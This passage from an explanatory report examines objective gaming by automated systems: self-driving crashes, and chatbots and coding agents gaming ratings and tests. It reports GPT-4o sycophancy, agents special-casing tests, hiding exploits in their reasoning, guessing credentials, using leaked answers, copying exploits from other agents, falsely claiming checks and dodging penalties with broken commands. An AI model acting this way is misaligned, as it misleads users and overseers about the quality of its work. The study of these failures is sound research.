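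Customers also add to the pressure. In the same survey, 74.3% said they cared about prompt delivery, and 14.4% said they would follow up on an order once it was more than five minutes late.

An effect would be easier to measure in the red-light pilots, because they started in different places at different times. Police could compare accidents per 10,000 orders in the first pilot districts with the rate in similar districts that joined later. The platforms have the order counts and GPS tracks needed for this comparison.

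## Automated driving systems and what crash investigations found

The public evidence on delivery deadlines includes no log of what the software was doing when a rider crashed. Automated cars keep such logs, and investigators published a good part of them after two serious crashes in the United States. In both crashes, the car hit a woman on foot. One car delayed braking because of a rule meant to avoid false alarms, and the other drove on after the impact, dragging the woman, because of a rule meant to get it out of traffic. In both cases, the software also misread the scene. Whether these crashes count as objective gaming depends on how much of the harm came from the rule and how much from the misreading.

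### Tempe, 2018: a one-second delay to prevent false alarms

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The fullest account is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault.

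Uber's software sorted each object it detected into a type (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and predicted the object's path from its type and past positions. Whenever the software changed an object's type, it discarded the object's past positions. It treated an "other" object as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian and could observe her speed. In this case, it never classified her as a pedestrian.

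| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the last two predictions |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
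| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator turns the wheel |

The small drop in speed before the last second had nothing to do with her. The car was approaching a planned right turn.

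Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, about 70% of gravitational acceleration, or braking that built up faster than 5 meters per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, looked for another path, and gave the operator a chance to take over. It did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, it braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently.

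Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because of false alarms, in which the software would detect a hazard that wasn't there and make an extreme maneuver. The case for calling the crash objective gaming is that the rule cuts false alarms even if the software gets no better at recognizing hazards, since a car that does nothing for a second can't overreact during that second. It does this by removing some of the protection that emergency braking exists to provide. The second rule removed more of that protection, since it ruled out hard braking exactly when the software expected a crash.

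Preventing false alarms is also partly a safety goal, because a car that brakes hard for no visible reason is easy to hit from behind. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode over the previous 18 months, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those followed needless braking. The agency accepted that a brief delay before braking "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in an experimental system. It objected to combining the delay with a design that didn't brake when braking could only soften a crash.

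The case for misperception is that by the time the delay began, there was little left to save. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 meters from the woman. With immediate braking at 7 meters per second squared, and no limit on jerk, its speed on reaching her would have been

$$v=\sqrt{19.3^2-2\times 7\times 22}\approx 8\ \text{meters per second}$$

or about 18 mph. But the software did limit jerk, which changes the answer a great deal. These are rough calculations that ignore any lag in the brakes themselves:

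| Response at 1.2 seconds | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| No delay, with Uber's jerk limit at the time | 35 mph |
| No delay, with the looser jerk limit Uber adopted after the crash | 24 mph |
| No delay and no jerk limit | 18 mph |

So removing the delay alone would have made only a modest difference. The limit on how sharply the car could start braking mattered more, and it mattered because the software had recognized the danger so late.

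An earlier and better prediction would have made the emergency response unnecessary. Uber reran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software, which kept an object's past positions when reclassifying it and accounted for jaywalking. The newer software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. The simulation was Uber's own, but the crash timeline supports the result because the car's sensors had detected her early enough to avoid her.

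Even the misperception resulted partly from the system's design. The NTSB notes that the system made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians, although Uber's operators said they met them routinely and Uber trained them for it. Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the car with this braking active avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber disabled it because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's, not because of false alarms.

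The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which allowed it to run more test cars.

Designers therefore wrote this gap into the system, but the delay was a secondary cause. The misperception created the emergency, and the braking rules then removed most of the remaining chance to reduce the force of the impact. The objective is clear from Uber's statement to the NTSB, but there is much less evidence of how well the delay served it, because the report has no count of false alarms with and without the delay. Uber said that false alarms did not increase after it dropped the delay, but by then it was testing at no more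 than 25 mph, down from 45.

### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over with a person under the car

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of an empty robotaxi. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). It ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

Cruise commissioned a legal report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and an engineering report from the consultancy Exponent, and Cruise (2024) filed both with a California regulator. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines:

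| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal. The robotaxi is moving at about 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. It has sped up to about 13.5 mph. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the next lane at 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering. |
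| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. The software records a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops. |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph. |
| 5.8 | The software detects abnormal wheel rotation and begins to stop the car. |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest. |

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated what the car had hit and on which side, rated the severity and chose a response. In this crash, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the software recorded a side impact and chose a milder response, meant to move the car to the outermost lane and stop it there. Engineers call the intended result a "minimal risk condition".

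Exponent identified a perception error as the root cause of the second movement. Just before the impact, the relevant laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. Exponent also found a contributing error in the map. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, but the map showed the lane's edge incorrectly, so the software kept searching for somewhere to stop.

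This explanation is strong. If the software had located the impact correctly, Cruise's existing rules would have kept the car where it was. According to Exponent, the software's trouble recognizing the woman as a pedestrian did not affect its response, because after a collision it treated everything other than a motor vehicle as a vulnerable road user (a person outside a vehicle).

But that last detail also supports the opposite reading, because when the robotaxi moved off, its software had registered a collision with something it had to treat as a person, and its rules still allowed it to drive on. The car pulled over because of the error about which side she was on, but Cruise had already decided that pulling over could be acceptable after the side of the car hit a person. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would not have continued without finding out what had happened. Cruise's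 recall the following month described the problem in similar terms. According to the summary by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car could try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after a collision.

The pullover's goal concerned the car's position. Koopman notes that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, is only a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk may not be as low as possible. A car parked at the edge of the road with someone trapped beneath it could satisfy that description. The robotaxi started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, while Cruise's remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact. Waiting for them would have blocked the lane only briefly. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped after 20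 feet, because the cars were programmed to look for a safe place for up to 100 feet or a full block.

It is harder to establish why Cruise let its cars pull over so quickly. Koopman speculates that heavy criticism of robotaxis stranded in traffic may have influenced the design, but does not present this as a finding. Exponent reviewed Cruise's documents on the maneuver's purpose and the criteria for where a car may pull over. Its public report states that the aim was to move the car away from active traffic, but the details are redacted.

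Cruise hired the firms that wrote both reports. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel also had GM as a client, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible. On that assumption, the comparison with an alert human driver is more credible because it is unfavorable to Cruise.

Cruise's rule played a larger part here than Uber's delay did in Tempe, because it set a stopped car in motion, while the delay left a moving car on its existing course. But the rule needed two false inputs to do so, and the record doesn't show that Cruise knowingly accepted a greater risk of injury to keep traffic moving. There is good evidence that the rule was too permissive, but only weak evidence that this resulted from putting clear lanes ahead of safety.

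### Rolling stops and school buses

Tesla's designers clearly intended the behavior that led to its recall in early 2022. In its filing with NHTSA, Tesla described a feature of its "Full Self-Driving" test software that let a car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. The feature worked only on roads with low speed limits and when the software detected no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The recall covered nearly 54,000 cars. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature, and removed the feature with a software update.

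Many people make rolling stops at empty intersections, but the law requires a full stop. Tesla chose the speed and wrote the conditions for its software's rolling stops, so the behavior did not emerge from the software optimizing for time. The feature worked as Tesla intended but defeated the purpose of traffic law.

Investigators know what the cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, did but have not said why. Waymo's December 2025 recall concerned cars that could pass a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm after slowing or stopping (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). Waymo said it had finished updating the software in November 2025.

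In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

Neither side's evidence is conclusive. The later incidents show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but the update may still have made it less frequent, since more driving and closer attention from schools could each have raised the count. A lack of citations is weak evidence of improvement, because schools are closed for much of the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

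NHTSA is investigating the causes and, as of November 2026, had not attributed the incidents to the way Waymo trained its software or to the objectives of its planner, the part that chooses the car's path. The cars slowed or stopped first, which suggests that the software had detected something. It may have classified the bus as an ordinary stopped vehicle that it could drive around, or lost track of the stop arm. It may also have assigned too low a value to waiting, the only one of these three possibilities that would be a problem with the objective.

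### California's count of disengagements

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies that test automated cars on public roads to report each year how often they disengaged the system, either because the technology failed or because the test driver had to take over for safety. Journalists and companies divided miles driven by disengagements and ranked the companies by the result.

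A company can improve that figure by choosing easier roads. Suppose its software needs one disengagement per 1,000 miles in the city and one per 10,000 miles in the suburbs:

| Miles in the city | Miles in the suburbs | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 11 | 1,818 |
| 2,000 | 18,000 | 3.8 | 5,263 |

The result almost triples without any change to the software. A company can also tell its test drivers to take over less readily, which improves the figure but makes the tests more dangerous. Because the rule covers only takeovers related to failures or safety, somebody has to judge which ones qualify. In Uber's test cars, for example, an operator who had taken over was supposed to press one of two icons on a tablet, "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation or "Autonomy" for odd but harmless software behavior.

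A plain count also ignores severity. On the fatal drive in Tempe, the system had disengaged uneventfully about 19 minutes before the crash, and the operator disengaged it again by turning the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. Each would add one to the total. (Arizona had no such reporting rule, so neither went into a public count.)

Vogt criticized the measure in 2020, arguing that disengagements are a poor indicator of whether a car is ready for commercial service. He had an interest in the matter, but the arithmetic supports his argument. The arithmetic doesn't prove that any particular company manipulated its figures. If one did, the gaming would be the work of people trying to look good to a regulator and the public, not of an optimizing system.

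In April 2025 the DMV proposed replacing the disengagement reports with other data, including system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking. Companies would then find it harder to look safe by redefining a takeover, but they could game the new measures too. Uber's one-second delay would have lowered a count of hard-braking events, and Cruise's quick pullover would have lowered a count of cars stuck in traffic. The new data would be more useful alongside crash reports, which NHTSA has required for certain automated vehicles since 2021.

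### The planner's cost function

The strongest evidence that a car had traded safety for something else would be the formula its planner uses to compare possible paths. Engineers call this a cost function. A simplified version, in which the planner picks the path with the lowest cost, is

$$\text{cost} = \text{delay} + \text{discomfort} + w \times \text{estimated probability of harm}$$

where *w* is the weight that the designers give to harm. Suppose a car is behind a stopped school bus. Waiting costs 30 points, all for delay. Passing costs 5 points for delay and discomfort, plus whatever the formula adds for risk.

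| Weight on harm (*w*) | Estimated probability of harm | Cost of passing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.001 | 55 | Wait |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 15 | Pass |
| 50,000 | 0.0001 | 10 | Pass |

The second and third rows describe illegal passes that would look the same to a witness but have different causes. In the second, the car passes because its designers put too little weight on harm, while in the third, the software's estimate of the danger is too low, perhaps because it failed to detect the stop arm.

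The San Francisco log contains an example of this ambiguity. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was walking across its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. She did leave the lane, as predicted, but Koopman notes that California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down. Determining whether the planner also put too little weight on the danger of speeding up toward her would require knowing its cost function, and Exponent's description of the planner is almost entirely redacted to protect confidential business information.

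The NTSB's report on Tempe discloses much more. It gives Uber's thresholds for emergency braking and the length of the delay, but not how the planner weighed smoothness against risk before an emergency began. The agency could explain the crash without that information, just as a company can describe a defect for a recall without publishing the planner's formula. Some planners learn from driving examples and may have no explicit formula to publish.

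Investigators could still learn a lot by replaying a crash with one thing changed at a time. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash changed several things at once, so it showed that the newer software would have avoided the woman but not which change was responsible. To test the two explanations separately in the San Francisco case, investigators could replay the log once with the correct point of impact and the original rules, and once with the original error and a rule against moving after hitting a person. Only the company can run these replays, unless a regulator demands the software.

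## Chatbots and coding agents trained on ratings and tests

Car companies have mostly kept the weights in their planners secret. OpenAI hasn't published the reward weights it uses to train ChatGPT either, but in May 2025 it explained in unusual detail what went wrong when it changed them.

After an update, GPT-4o, one of the language models behind ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call such behavior sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it probably resulted from several changes made together, one of which rewarded the model for getting good ratings from users.

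### How thumbs-up data can change the winning reply

In the last stage of training, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure such things as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users, and OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

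Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into an untested business. A candid reply sets out the risks, while a flattering one calls the plan brilliant. If *P* is a reply's score from the primary signal, *T* its score from user ratings and *w* the weight on those ratings, then

$$\text{combined score} = (1-w)\,P + w\,T$$

With invented scores out of ten, the winner depends on *w*:

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
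|---|---|---|
| Primary signal (*P*) | 8 | 5 |
| User ratings (*T*) | 4 | 9 |
| Combined score, *w* = 0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Combined score, *w* = 0.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Combined score, *w* = 0.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

The flattering reply wins once *w* exceeds 3/8, although the replies and their separate scores haven't changed.

OpenAI often tests small changes separately and then combines them, which can hide a problem that appears only in the combination. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. In the example, suppose one change raises *w* from 0.2 to 0.3, and another raises the primary signal's score for the flattering reply from 5 to 6. The first change alone leaves the candid reply ahead, 6.8 to 6.2, and the second alone leaves it ahead, 7.2 to 6.6. With both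 changes, the flattering reply wins, 6.9 to 6.8.

### The launch and the rollback

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk with each new model before release said that it "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

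The A/B tests were a poor check on this problem because OpenAI judges them partly by thumbs-up ratings and by which of two replies people prefer. If people tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test that counts their ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) writes that the biggest mistake was letting the metrics overrule the testers.

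The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

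The update clearly went against OpenAI's intentions, because the company's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy. In that respect it differs from the case of Facebook's news feed, where the company kept using its engagement score for years after its researchers found problems with it.

The evidence about the cause is weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It published no weights, no figures from the A/B tests and no comparison with a model trained without the new signal. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

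It is also unclear how much the use of ratings changed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, described learning from thumbs-up data as part of the company's usual method and said this update had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is probably a better proxy, but it takes longer to measure, and a person can stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that gives bad advice.

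### Flattery since the rollback

Chatbots still agree with people more than they should, at least in experiments. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) studied conversations in which people discussed decisions with GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2. Another language model rated the chatbots' replies for agreement and flattery. Both ratings indicated sycophancy on average across 30 tasks, but neither showed a substantial trend toward greater sycophancy over time.

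Those ratings are hard to interpret in a single conversation. By the study's main measure, a chatbot is sycophantic if it offers more considerations for a person's initial leaning than against it, but sometimes the person's first idea is right. An average over many tasks is more convincing, though it still doesn't show how much agreement would have been appropriate.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had people rate chatbots designed to be more or less sycophantic, and divided their impressions into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People tended to prefer chatbots that seemed more excited and less obsequious, while uncritical agreement had almost no relation to how much they liked a chatbot. Training on ratings might therefore produce an enthusiastic chatbot more readily than a groveling one, but the study didn't test this by training a model.

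Users also disagree about whether sycophancy is a fault. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern in about 9% of the online discussions it examined, for example that ChatGPT would validate harmful thoughts or encourage people to cut off relationships. Other users welcomed the sycophancy, and some compared it to a therapist's acceptance. Users therefore don't all intend the same thing when they rate a response, and someone who wants comfort after a bad day may give the same rating as someone who wants a business plan checked, but for opposite reasons.

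Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in its Claude Sonnet 5 model since Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is the company's assessment of its own product, published in the model's system card, a document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model.

None of this research isolates the effect of user ratings on a deployed chatbot. In a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on human feedback made a model's incorrect answers more convincing without making its answers more correct. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as an example of the more general problem of imperfect rewards, which also affects coding agents.

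### Why more passed tests can mean less correct code

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, change code and run programs. Developers usually train it by giving it programming tasks and rewarding it when its code passes automated tests. Tests are still a proxy, though they seem more objective than a thumbs-up. Code can pass every available test and still fail at the job. In the crudest case, the agent writes a program that returns the answers the tests expect without calculating anything.

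Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this kind of training makes a model worse. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that pass, and *q* the share of those passing answers that are wrong. If the tests never reject a correct answer, the share of correct answers is

$$p_{\text{correct}} = p\,(1-q)$$

Training rewards *p* and ignores *q*. Suppose *p* rises from 50% to 70% while *q* rises from 10% to 40%. The pass rate has gone up by 20 points, but the share of correct answers has fallen from 45% to 42%. In general, correctness falls whenever

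$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of the passing answers is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because more answers pass. Feedback can make the loss worse, because wrong answers contribute more to the next round of training as their share of the passing answers grows. Moya and colleagues show that other effects can outweigh this feedback.

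Even a carefully kept training record won't show which passing answers were wrong, because it lists which answers passed and would look the same if they had all been correct. Collecting more results from the same tests doesn't help. Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, which check whether some of the passing answers are correct, and use the results to correct the training. In their experiment with a language model, reward rose and correctness fell under ordinary training, while with audits fewer wrong answers passed and correctness increased. Audits are expensive if people have to do them, which is why companies use automated tests.

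### Test-gaming during training

Most of the figures come from companies, which can see gaming in training more easily than anyone else. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported how often three models gamed the task in two of the company's training environments (sets of tasks together with the software that runs and scores them). The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 54% of attempts in one environment and 4% in the other. The rates were 15% and 2% for Opus 4, and 13% and 2% for Sonnet 4.

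The same model gamed one of the two environments more than ten times as often as the other, so its rate in a single environment isn't a general measure of its honesty.

Anthropic credited several changes: it monitored training more closely, trained human reviewers to recognize gaming, removed some weaknesses in its environments, and made its instructions match the behavior that training rewarded. The company introduced them alongside new models, so the figures don't show how much each change helped.

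Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that by September 2026 the model cheated successfully in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. Despite this low overall rate, the model learned to guess login credentials because some environments in which it practiced using a computer accidentally rewarded doing so, and it carried the habit over to other environments. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs.

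In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it exploits tests, using training environments from the company's real products. They told models how to make failing code register as a pass, either in the instructions or through additional training documents, and then rewarded them for passing. According to Hu and colleagues, the training led the models to use exploits based on this knowledge. The models also sometimes produced misaligned reasoning, which pursued ends their developers did not want, and then gave final answers that looked safe.

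Because the researchers had supplied the knowledge, the study shows what training on exploitable tests can do, but not how often ordinary product training does it. Models may pick up similar knowledge anyway, since documentation about testing software is easy to find online.

Hu and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, repeated the basic design on four openly available models. They trained the models with a grader that could be fooled and used a stricter one only to check the results. When the instructions described the exploits, the pass rate on the weak grader rose during training while the rate on the strict one stayed near zero. Forbidding the exploits delayed and reduced them but didn't prevent them. Exploits also emerged when the models had learned about them only from earlier training documents. In that version, the models' written reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the exploits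 in two models and nearly all of them in the other two. This concealment appeared without being rewarded, so reading a model's reasoning is not a dependable way to catch gaming.

### Test-gaming in evaluations

Evaluations provide the largest body of evidence, and outsiders can run them. Some evaluations give a model a task it can't complete honestly, for example because one of the tests contains a mistake. The model should tell the user. In one of Anthropic's tasks, the model had to write a program that calculates integrals, and a test required about 0.15 where the correct answer was about 0.84. Opus 4 wrote a special case that produced the wrong number, and mentioned this in its closing note. When instructed not to do such things, Opus 4 reported the faulty test and left the program correct. Sonnet 3.7 wrote a special case with or without the instruction.

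The figures for the later models below come from *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview:

| Model | Gaming rate on impossible coding tasks | Rate with an instruction not to game the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |

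The first column falls steadily, but the second doesn't, because the instruction helped Opus 4.6 much less than it had helped Opus 4. In another set of impossible tasks, which involved operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 gamed more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24%). Anthropic may have changed the tasks between the two reports, so small differences between the older and newer models mean little. Anthropic also corrected its figure for Opus 4 with the instruction from 5% to 19% after finding an error.

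These rates come from tasks Anthropic designed to provoke gaming, and are much higher than one would expect in ordinary work. They also count disclosed and concealed workarounds together, although the difference matters a lot to anyone using the code.

The size of the improvement depends on how gaming is detected. On a set of difficult problems that have honest solutions, Anthropic's detection software flagged 44% of Sonnet 3.7's attempts and 4% of Sonnet 4's, a drop of about nine-tenths. Tests hidden from the models gave rates of 23% and 12%, a drop of about half. The hidden tests may count honest mistakes as gaming, while the detection software may miss new kinds of gaming. The true improvement could lie between the two figures.

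Independent researchers have also used hidden tests. In *SpecBench* (2026), agents received a description of a program and visible tests for its individual features. Hidden tests then used the same features together, as a real user would. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code, and was wider for smaller models. *SpecBench* treats the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong because features that work separately often fail together in honestly written programs, especially long ones. The gap does measure how much a customer who trusted the visible tests would overestimate how well the program works.

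Some agents look for an existing answer instead of solving the problem. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave current models problems they had not seen before, in a setting that contained no answers. Nearly every model looked for one anyway, mostly on the hardest problems, though the models differed in how often they tried and how far they went. Gui argues that they learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. This explanation is plausible and fits what Anthropic reported about guessed credentials, but people outside the companies can't inspect the training to confirm it.

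Gaming can also spread from one agent to another. Hu and colleagues gave commercial models a few passing solutions to other problems, written by an agent that had learned to exploit the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 used the same kind of exploit in about 52% of its own solutions after seeing three examples, and in about 85% after seeing ten. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 15% to 17%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in under 1%. Having the agent or a separate model review the code reduced exploits in the finished work, although separate reviewers sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

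OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that, on tasks chosen to tempt the models into dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol made false statements about its coding work four times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. For instance, Sol said that it had checked something when it hadn't. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 used leaked answers without telling the user at about the same rate as earlier models, while Opus 5 had done so significantly more often.

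### Paying customers' work

Much less is public about how often coding agents do this in work for customers. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that Sonnet 3.7 tended to game tests, particularly in settings such as Claude Code, its commercial coding tool. But the percentages it published came from training and evaluations.

OpenAI came closer to real work by replaying tasks that its own employees had given to coding agents. It took 54,218 past conversations, had each model produce a new final turn, and simulated the computer's responses. Software that checked for any kind of misbehavior flagged minor problems in 13.6% of Astra's turns and 19.5% of Sol's, and reward hacking was among the categories that were less common with Astra. Serious problems, such as deleting data without permission, were far rarer, with 34 cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in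 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol, which could have made Astra behave better. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed this awareness, the drop in serious problems from Sol to Astra was about the same. But employees of an AI company are not typical customers, and OpenAI itself warns against treating the results as a direct measure of outside use.

The best evidence from customers' work comes from Cursor, which sells a coding tool with an agent called Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. They describe two occasions when the agent learned to game its reward.

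The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue a broken command when it was likely to fail at a task. Suppose, for illustration, that success earns 1 point and failure loses 1. An attempt with a 20% chance of success averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, while a broken command counts as 0. Breaking the command gives a higher average score whenever the chance of success is below half. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken commands as failures, so even an attempt that is unlikely to succeed has a higher average score than a broken command.

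On the second occasion, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. This was harder to recognize as gaming because a question is often the right response to a vague request. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward to stop the decline.

In these cases, as with Criteo's ad bidder, the software learned to exploit a gap in the scoring rule, and the company then changed the rule. The software's behavior went against what both Cursor and its customers wanted. Cursor's account identifies the objective and the flaw in each case, which makes it good evidence of cause. However, the account is the company's own, and it doesn't include how many customers the gaming affected or for how long.

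Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is a greater risk in training on live use but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when the work isn't done, whereas a simulated test records a higher score. In an A/B test of a version trained this way, the agent's edits stayed in customers' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The argument is strongest for failures that users can see, such as a command that doesn't run. It is weaker for code that works at first but breaks later, and weaker still for flattery, since the users who tried the new GPT-4o seemed to like it.

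## What incident databases and official investigations can show

Cursor could have repaired its reward signal without telling anyone. Companies in some industries, such as aviation, have long had to report incidents. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) pointed out that AI had no such requirement, so analysts had to work from whatever became public. Several organizations now collect reports of AI failures. Their collections hold thousands of entries but are a poor guide to how often objective gaming occurs.

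### Four collections

The AI Incident Database's stated scope is "harms or near harms realized in the real world" by deployed AI systems. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor took aviation as the model and argued that companies kept making the same mistakes because they lacked a collective memory. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event into one entry. The database added 148 entries from May through July 2026, bringing the numbering to Incident 1618 (Atherton, 2026).

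The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a much larger monitor with much less human work. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service supplies clusters of articles about AI, and language models classify each cluster as describing an incident (actual harm), a hazard (harm that could plausibly follow) or neither.

In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. The total includes entries that do not describe failures, such as recent ones on a speech by the head of MI6 about AI risks and a cryptocurrency exchange's fund for better encryption. Two entries cover the same fall in the price of Bitcoin.

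MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to reclassify reports from the AI Incident Database and collects no incidents of its own. It uses the models because human review is becoming impractical as the number of reports grows, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). MIT says the software agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but still recommends treating the patterns as indicative.

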